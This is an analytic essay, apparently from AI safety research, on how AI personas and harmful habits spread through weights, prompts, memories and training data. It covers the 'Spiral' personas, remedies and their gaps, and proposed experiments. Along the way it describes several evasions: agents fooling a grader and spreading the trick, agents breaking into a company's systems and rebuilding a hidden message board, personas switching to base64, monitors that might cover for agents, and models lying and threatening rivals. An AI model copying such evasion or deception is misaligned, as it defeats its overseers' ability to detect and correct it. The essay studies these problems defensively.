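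Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. A few cases appeared early in the year, then the number jumped at the start of April. The especially flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 28, which many people blamed, came too late to have started the rise. Users credited a feature released on April 10 that let ChatGPT remember past chats. Lopez thinks a March 27 update to GPT-4o fits best, though her argument rests only on timing.

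Her timeline continues with introductions in May, projects in June and long exchanges between personas in July. She warns that she arranged the stages this way partly for the sake of the story, and that individual cases varied a lot. By August, the phenomenon was declining.

Users spread the personas with two kinds of text. A **seed** is a short prompt meant to produce a persona of this type, usually by loosening the model's normal restrictions and describing the character. A **spore** is a file that defines a particular persona so that it can reappear in a new chat or in another company's model. People shared seeds widely but mostly kept spores for their own use. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona with the right character.

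Many of the manifestos had a further purpose, which was to get Spiral ideas into the training data of future models. A small amount of text can sometimes be enough for this. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, after which chatbots described the condition to users as real. (A chatbot with a search tool could also have found the papers online, without any training on them.)

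Lopez reported in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, that about 30% of cases led to a project such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. She estimated the total at about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), though the number is uncertain.

### Copied personas and ones that arose afresh

Seeds clearly could copy a persona, but they may have caused only a minority of cases. Lopez says the behaviour usually seemed to appear without a seed. Some users were upset to find their private revelations in other people's posts and assumed somebody had stolen them, which suggests that the same themes were arising independently. Lopez also got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. According to TechRepublic, the model's training data ended in August 2024, so it can't have learned the style from posts in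 2025.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found related themes when they ran an automated search for self-spreading texts. The search repeatedly produced messages about consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, with words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes", whatever the message was supposed to promote. A text about whale conservation included a request for other agents to share an insight "still trembling from the deep". The researchers suggest that models may associate this style with the spread of ideologies. However, their models were more recent than Gemma 3 and may have been trained on text about the Spiral personas.

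The choice of remedy depends on which route was more common. If most personas arose directly from GPT-4o's weights, deleting every seed on the internet would have prevented relatively few of them, while changing or withdrawing GPT-4o would have prevented most. Lopez's evidence suggests that most did arise this way, since nearly all the cases she found started with GPT-4o. Seeds would matter more later, once people wanted the personas back and had to get them from models less prone to producing them.

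A critic in the discussion of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that Lopez had said too little about what the users believed. The critic compared calling the personas parasites to describing Christianity as a peculiar kind of text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Users who believed they were helping a trapped, conscious being had an ordinary motive for posting its manifestos. Another commenter replied that one can study how a text spreads whether or not its claims are true. The critic agreed, but said that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people pass them on. Lopez replied that an altruistic host can still have a parasite, and that the personas had also encouraged users to feel specially important.

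The critic's point seems right for choosing remedies. Users copied the seeds, and some quit when they no longer believed. Lopez says the most common trigger for losing belief was a lie too blatant to accept. In one case CivAI quotes, a user thought for six months that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged the persona's claims and the story no longer seemed credible. Changing a user's mind can stop transmission without removing a pattern from any of the four levels.

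### How OpenAI suppressed the Spiral personas

According to the write-up of the persona self-replication experiment, the wave ended after OpenAI first trained its models not to support "awakened" personas, then rerouted suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The training acts on the weights and, through them, on the persona. Rerouting leaves the user's text unchanged but sends it to different weights that are less likely to support the persona. Removing GPT-4o is a release control. None of the three measures affects the seeds and spores that people have already posted, and the prompts are still available.

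OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought the older model back for paying users within days because so many people protested. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the messages asking for its return were clearly written by GPT-4o.

If personas helped recruit the protesters, this is the closest either case comes to influence-seeking, because the pattern would have helped keep the model that carried it in use. But people also ask chatbots to write their complaints. In its account of the decision, OpenAI (2026) says that some paying customers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth.

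The second retirement, on February 13, 2026, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged. OpenAI said that newer models had improved personalities and more settings for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Its announcement didn't mention Spiral personas. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that 0.1% at about 100,000 people. Even if all of Lopez's 10,000 cases had still been active and using GPT-4o, they would have made up only about a tenth of those users.

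Posting about the Spiral fell after each retirement. In March 2026, Lopez reported that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped since August 2025. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reported in August 2026 that such posts had dropped sharply after the February retirement. Yet Lopez said that about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. The two estimates suggest that most of the accounts that kept posting after the first retirement also continued after the second. The drop in posts might then reflect fewer new cases, or the same people posting less. But both estimates are round numbers, and Lopez may have been repeating the earlier one.

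Withdrawing GPT-4o plausibly caused much of the decline, given how many cases began with it. But there was no control group, and a lot else changed. OpenAI's training and rerouting overlapped with the retirements. On the same day in February, it also removed GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT. Press coverage of "AI psychosis" may have put some people off, and others may have lost interest.

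OpenAI could make a better comparison using its records. Paying users got GPT-4o back in August 2025 and free users didn't, so the company could check whether Spiral themes declined faster in free users' conversations. The two groups differ in other ways, but changes in each group over time would still be more informative than Reddit posts.

### The three conditions for suppression

The experimenters think that OpenAI's success depended on three conditions, and that suppression might have failed without any one of them:

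1. OpenAI had full control of the weights and of the hardware they ran on.
2. It was willing to train specifically against these personas.
3. Other developers didn't offer the personas a refuge, or trained against them too.

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, users could have kept running the model that started most of the cases. But the company didn't use all the control it had. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before the February retirement, some users were already building their own versions through the API, using the original GPT-4o to train them.

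The second condition was only partly met, because some customers wanted the qualities that had made the personas attractive. OpenAI restored GPT-4o once and used feedback from its fans to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also gave the newer models safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. A company with fewer other products might have decided that the users attached to GPT-4o were worth keeping.

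Lopez found that users had moved some of the personas to other companies' models (Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude), often at the persona's own suggestion. None of these models suited the personas as well as GPT-4o had. The experimenters say that such moves generally don't preserve the character well, because pasting an old conversation into a model with different weights doesn't reliably bring back the same persona.

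That may be changing as businesses find customers for mystical chatbots. Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys apps that offer users an awakening, a conversation with their higher self or the voice of a guru. One character, The Architect, began as a free custom version of ChatGPT built by the spiritual teacher Robert Edward Grant. Within about eighteen months, it moved to Grant's own messaging platform and then became a paid feature of the streaming service Gaia. Gaia says its AI guides received more than two million prompts in their first sixty days.

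These businesses don't appear to be preserving the old Spiral personas, but they have little reason to train this sort of behaviour out of a model, because it is close to what they sell. Some still depend on the large developers. According to its terms, AwakeningApp runs on ChatGPT, so a change to OpenAI's models could affect it too.

### Douglas's predictions at the end of 2026

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas predicted that the personas would split into distinct strains according to how they spread. A strain that depends on a long relationship with one user should become fairly mild, because that user has to stay well enough to keep talking. A strain that spreads through training data can do more harm and still spread, because the user only has to upload a manifesto. Douglas wrote that if the phenomenon still had the same dynamics, look and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence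 against strong selection. Personas that freely mixed several routes of spreading would also count against the parasite comparison.

No study appears to have sorted Spiral cases by how they spread, so there is no direct test. Two newer developments look a little like new strains, though nobody has shown that either descends from the Spiral personas. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that AI agents seemingly created on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Pollak's commercial chatbots, which companies designed, also serve different audiences through different channels. The cases in Lopez's 2025 account already mixed routes, and a single user often kept up a private relationship, spread seeds and wrote for future training data.

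The prediction therefore remains unconfirmed, and the little evidence available leans slightly against it. Douglas allowed for this outcome. If each generation takes days or weeks and few people are affected, there may be too few rounds of copying for strains to separate. The number of people posting has since fallen.

He also predicted that useful behaviours, such as seeking continuity and spreading seeds, would outlast decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols. The decorative features have lasted better than he expected. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, from August 2026, still describes the spiral as the central image in communities concerned with AI sentience. Douglas had suggested that spirals might help the pattern spread because they are associated with recursion and growth. That could be true, but the prediction is harder to test if any symbol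 that survives can be reclassified as useful.

The prediction that matters most for remedies is that suppression would select for evasion, perhaps within months, through subtler personas, new symbols and unmonitored channels. There is no good evidence that this has happened. The best examples of evasion come from 2025, before the prediction. Two of Lopez's personas switched to base64, a standard text encoding, for a conversation their users probably couldn't read. When moderators removed Spiral posts from ordinary Reddit communities, users set up their own. The home-made versions of GPT-4o are a more recent response to a countermeasure.

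In all of these, a person or a model seems to have got around an obstacle on purpose. Douglas predicted that evasion would instead come from selection among variants. TechRepublic reports that newer models can still produce Spiral-like behaviour under some conditions, but incomplete training would explain that without any adaptation by the personas. Successful evasion would also be hard to detect, because a researcher who searches for spirals and alchemical symbols won't find a persona that has stopped using them.

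Douglas was less sure about harm. He expected cases to polarize, with more quiet, harmless relationships and continued dramatic ones. Lopez judged that most of the personas she found were harmful, mainly because they encouraged false beliefs, whereas Pollak, a psychiatrist, thinks many AI-related spiritual experiences are benign or even valuable. Lopez and Pollak looked at different groups of people, and neither measured how harm was changing over time. Public posts can't be used to determine this, because people don't post about the quiet cases.

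## Patterns that survive any single remedy, and what to research first

OpenAI used several remedies against both the goblin habit and the Spiral personas, and the evidence from each level suggests that other developers will often need more than one too. In the table below, "stops" means that a remedy, applied properly, prevents new carriers from appearing at that level. "Expression only" means that the remedy changes what people see, but copying continues.

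| Remedy | Weights | Persona | Prompt | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or unlearning | Stops if the removal is deep, otherwise expression only | Expression only | Nothing | Stops in successors built from the retrained weights |
| Steering or capping | Expression only | Expression only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Character training | Expression only | Stops if the model refuses rival characters | Nothing | Expression only |
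| Filtering inputs, or separating data from instructions | Nothing | Stops for characters that arrive as text | Stops for the text it catches or disarms | Nothing |
| Limiting and deleting memories | Nothing | Stops for characters kept in notes | Stops | Nothing once a developer has trained on the notes |
| Excluding training data by source | Stops text from entering new weights | Stops characters from passing through data | Nothing | Stops, except through copied weights |
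| Withdrawing a model | Stops, except for copies held elsewhere | Stops for that model | Nothing | Stops new descendants only |
| Keeping weights unpublished | Stops copying by outsiders, barring theft | Nothing | Nothing | Stops outsiders' own versions |

These entries describe the usual case. Steering can stop copying if people share a prompt only because they like the character it produces, and retraining can protect the prompt level if it teaches a model to ignore instructions in its notes. Many of the "stops" entries also overstate the remedy's effect, since filters miss reworded text and unlearning is often shallow. Even if those entries are taken at face value, no remedy stops copying at all four levels. Excluding training data by source covers the most levels, but it leaves every existing prompt and note in place.

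### What gets past each remedy

A pattern that crosses between levels can return to a level after someone removes it there. In the invented matrix, stopping all copying from weights to weights failed because prompts kept putting the pattern into new weights.

Something similar can happen within one level if agents have several ways to share text. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of a simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the agents got the other 34 falsely marked as solved. The trick spread through a shared library of knowledge and later through direct messages, so closing the library would have left another route open.

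Published weights and public text pose a different difficulty, since nobody controls all the copies. *Personality self replicators*, a 2026 post, considers agents like those built with OpenClaw. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguishes one such agent from another. Even with its history and to-do list, an agent's files would probably be no more than a millionth the size of a large model's weights. If an agent began copying itself onto new servers, hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each cut off something it needed. But an agent that could switch to a published model would no longer depend on any one provider. The post compares the problem to computer viruses such as Emotet. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in an operation against Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year. The post gives no example of an agent that has spread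 this way without human control.

People can also keep a pattern going despite every remedy in the table, as users did when they moved the personas described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* to other companies' models. A user can retype a deleted prompt or describe a lost character from memory, so the remedies that might work act on people's beliefs or incentives.

Finally, training incentives can keep producing a pattern even when agents don't copy it from each other. DeepMind's simulation combined this problem with copying. Deleting every mention of the trick would have slowed its spread, but any agent could have rediscovered it. Repairing the grader would have made every copy useless. Import AI also quotes DeepMind as saying that some agents were reluctant at first and took up the trick under competitive pressure, which suggests that the incentive also helped the trick spread.

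Deletion can achieve little when the cause remains. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI cleared the agents' improvised message board without knowing it existed, and the agents eventually set it up again. Agents mostly seem to have looked for others after getting stuck on their tasks. Clearing the board didn't change the tasks, and the agents could still reach the service that hosted it.

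### Why suppression depends on knowing more than the pattern

Many remedies require somebody to recognise a bad pattern before acting on it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that this works only while the suppressor has "some kind of epistemic advantage" over the influence-seeker, meaning that it knows or understands more.

If a company gives more responsibility to models that seem honest and cooperative, an influence-seeking model has a good reason to seem that way. A careless test can make things worse, because an influence-seeking model will try hard to pass it and the company will trust the model more afterwards. As AI systems become too complex for people to check, the company has to automate the checking. It then has to decide which automated checkers to trust, and those checkers are subject to the same incentive.

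Christiano adds that if developers are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade everyone to take the problem seriously.

The argument doesn't require a model that plans to deceive from the start. Developers could produce a deceptive model by repeatedly rejecting models that look bad on inspection, as with the honest tests that Redwood Research discusses. Anderson similarly claims that anything that breaks up groups of agents will tend to leave the more persistent and better-hidden groups. The message board fits this claim but is weak evidence for it, since nobody compared groups that came back with groups that didn't.

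Current models don't seem very good at this kind of evasion. Das and colleagues checked what agents did after reading a note that contained a bad goal. In 53% of the runs where an agent carried out the goal, it didn't mention this to the user. But agents also attempted the action in 32% of runs where the opportunity was missing or a safeguard was still on, compared with 72% when the opportunity was there. Agents that were good at avoiding suppression would have waited. The researchers had put the goals into the first agents' instructions, so goals that arose in training might produce more or less careful behaviour.

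Christiano's argument is most serious for remedies that target weights and personas, because developers mainly judge these remedies by how a model behaves, and an influence-seeking model would behave well while being judged. Reviews before release have the same weakness, and a model that gets through one by pretending can pass its motives on to its successors. At the prompt level, the argument applies to auditors that read notes and decide which ones look harmful.

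It matters much less for remedies that treat everything alike, because they don't require anyone to tell a good note from a bad one. An operator can delete all memories every week, deny every agent permission to write to other projects, or keep all of one model's outputs out of the next training set. A company can keep its weights private or retire a model on a date it set in advance. The operator still has to know where copies could be. That is usually easier, but not always, because an agent may have saved the same text in a file that nobody thought to clear.

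These remedies also depend on ordinary computer security. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting better at finding software flaws, which could let them bypass the restrictions. For example, an agent that can change the deletion schedule could avoid a weekly deletion.

### Whether combining remedies is enough

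Using several remedies together should help, since one can cover gaps in another. How much it helps depends on whether they fail in the same cases.

In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent that had saved a text in its character file passed it on in 55% of meetings, so a carrier that met ten new agents would produce 5.5 new carriers on average.

Suppose an operator adds two remedies that each block 60% of those copies. If their failures are unrelated, the number of new carriers falls to 5.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the text dies out. If they fail in exactly the same cases, it falls only to 5.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the text keeps spreading. Testing each remedy alone would give the same results in both situations.

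Shared failures are likely when copies of one model do the work, audit the notes and monitor the actions. Something in a shared codebase that misleads the agent may also mislead its monitor. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family, which is unusual at present. The monitor's motives matter too. Redwood Research expects that a monitor that seeks only its own reward would have little reason to cover for the agent it watches. A monitor that seeks to stay in use might cover for the agent, because exposing bad behaviour could lead the developer to withdraw both.

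Layers of defence that may seem separate can also share a point of failure when one company manages them, because it can remove them all for the same test. In the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

Remedies can also interfere with each other. Redwood Research expects inoculation prompting and satisfying a model's easily met preferences to become less effective if a company trains its model continuously on real work. Training agents to resist outside influence can have side effects. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed this training combined with some business-specific training,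 and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of training for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that holds firmly to its own goal may also be harder for its developers to correct.

A short warning about self-spreading texts has almost no drawbacks, while separating data from instructions or removing memory makes a system noticeably less useful. It would make sense to start with the warning, but Anderson suggests that it may have succeeded partly because texts that would really arise and spread are hard to simulate.

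When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of a social network for agents, their usual search failed to find a text that spread. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts drowned out the candidate texts. They had moderate success, on one model, only by adding ordinary malicious software that changed an agent's files directly. A warning can't protect an agent from a change it never gets to consider, so operators also need conventional security.

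The most drastic combination of remedies would remove long-term memory, forbid role-play and train every model to have no personality. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas warns of "cures worse than the disease" and says it would be sad to lose all model personality. He would rather make conditions favourable to personas that are good for their users, although he admits it may be hard to tell those from personas that only seem good.

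There is also a safety reason to agree with him. Redwood Research lists a stable character among its defences against bad goals that spread during use, and a model without one might be quicker to adopt whatever character a text supplies. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some support for this. Agents whose character file said only that their character was not yet defined picked up texts more readily than agents with the default file. But a vivid personality didn't necessarily protect them, and what the character cares about probably matters more. One agent playing a pirate accepted a harmful text and promised, in pirate language, to pass it on.

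Combined remedies are probably enough at present for patterns that stay inside one company's systems, provided the company keeps them in place. They don't solve the problem of patterns that spread through published weights, public text or determined users. A company has to address those by acting before release or by persuading people, and neither can be relied on to reach every copy.

### Disagreements about priorities

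*Persona self replication experiment* argues that AI safety researchers usually take "the AI" to mean the weights, and so concentrate on a model stealing its own weights or running unauthorized copies of itself. A persona doesn't need to move any weights if it can find another model that plays it well. It might even do any suspicious reasoning on a published model, outside a company's monitoring, and use a stronger private model for narrow technical jobs. The experimenters regard GPT-4o as roughly the weakest model that could support this kind of copying, so they expect newer models to make it easier.

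They make a good case that text deserves more attention, but a weaker one that weights deserve less. Their own persona had help from a stronger model and from people. *Personality self replicators* agrees that small text files are much easier to copy than weights, yet it ranks the danger from copied text lower, because a model able to steal its weights and run them elsewhere would probably be capable enough to pose a real risk of takeover. The post predicts that agents copied as text would do damage more like that of computer viruses, through scams, spam and wasted computing power, and describes them partly as a rehearsal for something worse.

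Researchers also disagree about timing. In 2025, Redwood Research called the spread of bad values through memory highly under-investigated, but expected research on it to be more productive once models used long-term memory better. Nobody knew what form that memory would take, and researchers might learn little from experiments on the wrong form.

By 2026, Redwood Research saw spread during use as a more urgent problem, calling it the most plausible near-term way for an AI to end up consistently working against its developers. It still thought this outcome quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at long-term planning and concealment.

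It also checked whether companies were considering the problem. Safety documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark didn't discuss it. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed it and argued that the model wasn't careful or strategic enough to spread bad goals unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected that argument to stop holding soon. It asked Anthropic to consider whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use.

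Others, including the critic of Redwood Research's 2025 essay, expect good training to prevent most later spread. A related argument is that earlier models in similar settings didn't spread bad goals, so a slightly better model probably won't. Redwood Research replies that more capable models could succeed where earlier ones failed. In its longer study of fitness-seeking, it concedes that thorough and realistic tests before release could be reasonable evidence against spread in current models. However, a dangerous goal may need to appear only once.

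The OpenAI incident supports each side a little. Agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that others were doing it, which looks like spread during use. But Anderson notes that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged badly behaved agents without corrupting any well-behaved ones. The group also pursued only the modest goal of getting answers to its tests, which fits the critic's expectation that cheating would spread before any desire for power.

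The 2025 case for waiting is now weaker because agents with text memories are in wide use and researchers have already run informative experiments on them. The case still applies to memories stored as numbers that people can't read, since nobody knows whether developers will adopt them widely or how they will work.

### Judging the priorities

Four criteria help compare these research topics: how much harm a pattern could do, how neglected the topic is, whether researchers can make progress, and whether people could undo the damage. Das and colleagues' ten-point harm scale also accounts for reversibility, with irreversible damage to an organisation at 5 and disabling a last line of defence at 7. The ratings below are rough because nobody has measured most of these things.

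| Research topic | Possible harm | Neglect | Tractability | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between agents through notes, files and messages | High where agents have broad permissions | Moderate, and falling | High, since tests take hours or days | Usually, unless an agent has already done lasting damage |
| Crossing from text into new weights | High, since one new model can reach many users | High | Moderate, with small models | Only by retraining, and not in published copies |
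| Bad dispositions in published weights | High | Moderate | Low, since removal methods work better on knowledge | No |
| Theft or escape of weights | Very high | Low | Moderate | No |
| Personas carried by people | Moderate, and mostly to individuals | Moderate | Low, since most conversations are private | Partly |
| Faulty rewards | High | Low, since companies also want useful models | Moderate | Usually, before release |

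On these ratings, research should start with how patterns cross from text into new weights. Companies already train models on model-written text, and a mistake in that training can outlast any clean-up of the notes it came from. Few experiments have followed a pattern through the whole loop, from notes into weights and back into notes. Spread between agents should come next because it is the easiest to measure, and the same experiments can cover both.

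Weight theft is still more dangerous, but it already gets a lot of attention, so an extra researcher might add less there. Testing for bad dispositions before publication also deserves more work than its low tractability suggests, because publication can't be undone.

Redwood Research divides effort differently because it considers only fitness-seeking. Besides the 30% for preventing it or training it out, it would give about 15% to AI control, 10% to making such motives safer, and 10% to satisfying them with few resources. It considers control underfunded and alignment training the least neglected area, since companies have commercial reasons to work on alignment training. This broadly fits the table, where faulty rewards score high on harm and low on neglect. Anyone who thinks most bad patterns arise anew should still prioritize better rewards.

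### Measuring reproduction numbers

The first experiment would estimate the entries of a real next-generation matrix. Researchers could pair a harmless habit, such as ending finished work with a fact about lighthouses, with a short instruction to recommend it to other agents. Giving each starting text its own random code word would help them trace which later texts came from it. Agents often reword what they pass on, so the researchers would also need a judge that could recognise the habit after the code word had disappeared.

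All the agents would run on an isolated network, and the experiment would have four parts:

1. **Prompts to prompts.** Agents that carry the text meet fresh agents, and the researchers count how many save the habit and recommend it later. Papadopoulos and colleagues keep this manageable by running a fixed number of meetings in each generation and sharing them among the newest carriers.
2. **Prompts to weights.** The researchers fine-tune fresh models on the agents' logs, varying the share of logs that contain the habit. They then check whether each model shows it with no prompt.
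3. **Weights to prompts.** Models that have picked up the habit run as agents with empty memories, and the researchers count how many write it into their notes.
4. **Weights to weights.** The researchers fine-tune those models on unrelated work or distil them into students, and check which of the new models keep the habit.

Every part needs a control group that never saw the text, because some agents might mention lighthouses anyway. The control matters even more for a pattern that incentives can produce. In DeepMind's simulation, a second group of agents with the same faulty grader but no library or messages would have shown how many agents find the trick by themselves.

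Each matrix entry depends on how likely a model is to learn the habit from a given set of logs, which laboratory experiments can measure, and on how often companies train on such logs, which only the companies know. Companies could publish rough rates without revealing the data.

Rare crossings would be the hardest to measure. A hundred meetings are enough to estimate a 55% chance of transmission to within about 10 percentage points. But if the habit transferred in none of a hundred training runs, the true chance could still be as high as 3%, which could matter a lot if each note ended up in many training sets. Small published models would keep the cost down, but some runs should train all the weights, because fine-tuning that doesn't can transfer traits that full training doesn't.

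The agents should also use more than one model. In one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, a bad goal got through in two of eight runs when GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote and read the note, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the note for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing only GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly underestimated the risk to a mixed team.

### Testing remedies singly and together

A second experiment could use the same habit to test four remedies: blocking agents from writing to each other's memories, clearing all memories on a schedule, keeping carriers' logs out of training data, and steering models away from talking about lighthouses. Researchers would test all 16 combinations, including no remedy, on ten separate networks each, for a total of 160 networks. They would count carriers and visible mentions of lighthouses, and measure success on ordinary tasks.

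If the argument for matching remedies to levels is right, steering should make the mentions rarer but leave the number of notes almost unchanged. Blocking writes should do the reverse at first, because existing carriers would keep mentioning lighthouses. Keeping logs out of training should have little effect until the researchers train a new generation of models, and a large effect after that. If steering cut the number of new notes as much as blocking writes did, the distinction between expression and transmission would be less useful than it seems.

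Testing the remedies in combination would show whether they miss the same copies. If two remedies each miss 40% of copies and their failures are unrelated, together they should miss about 16%. If they still miss close to 40%, the second adds almost nothing. At the end, the researchers should turn off every remedy and keep watching, because a pattern that seems to be gone may return from a single forgotten file.

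They could then repeat the experiment with reworded versions of the text, keeping the versions that spread best. That would test Douglas's prediction that countermeasures select for evasion, which the history of the Spiral personas couldn't settle. The researchers should delete the agents' files afterwards and keep the logs out of ordinary training data, even though the habit is harmless.

A model has no reason to protect facts about lighthouses, so neither experiment can test Christiano's worry about patterns that outthink their suppressors. Models also spread harmful texts less readily than harmless ones, so the measured rates might overstate how readily the patterns that matter most would spread. Redwood Research's proposed test, in which attackers control a small share of a model's actions, would come closer to testing a pattern that resists suppression. *Towards deployment time misalignment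 continuation evals* (2026) examines whether a well-behaved model carries on bad behaviour it inherits from other agents' work. Researchers could run such tests in the same isolated network once they knew how the harmless habit spread there.
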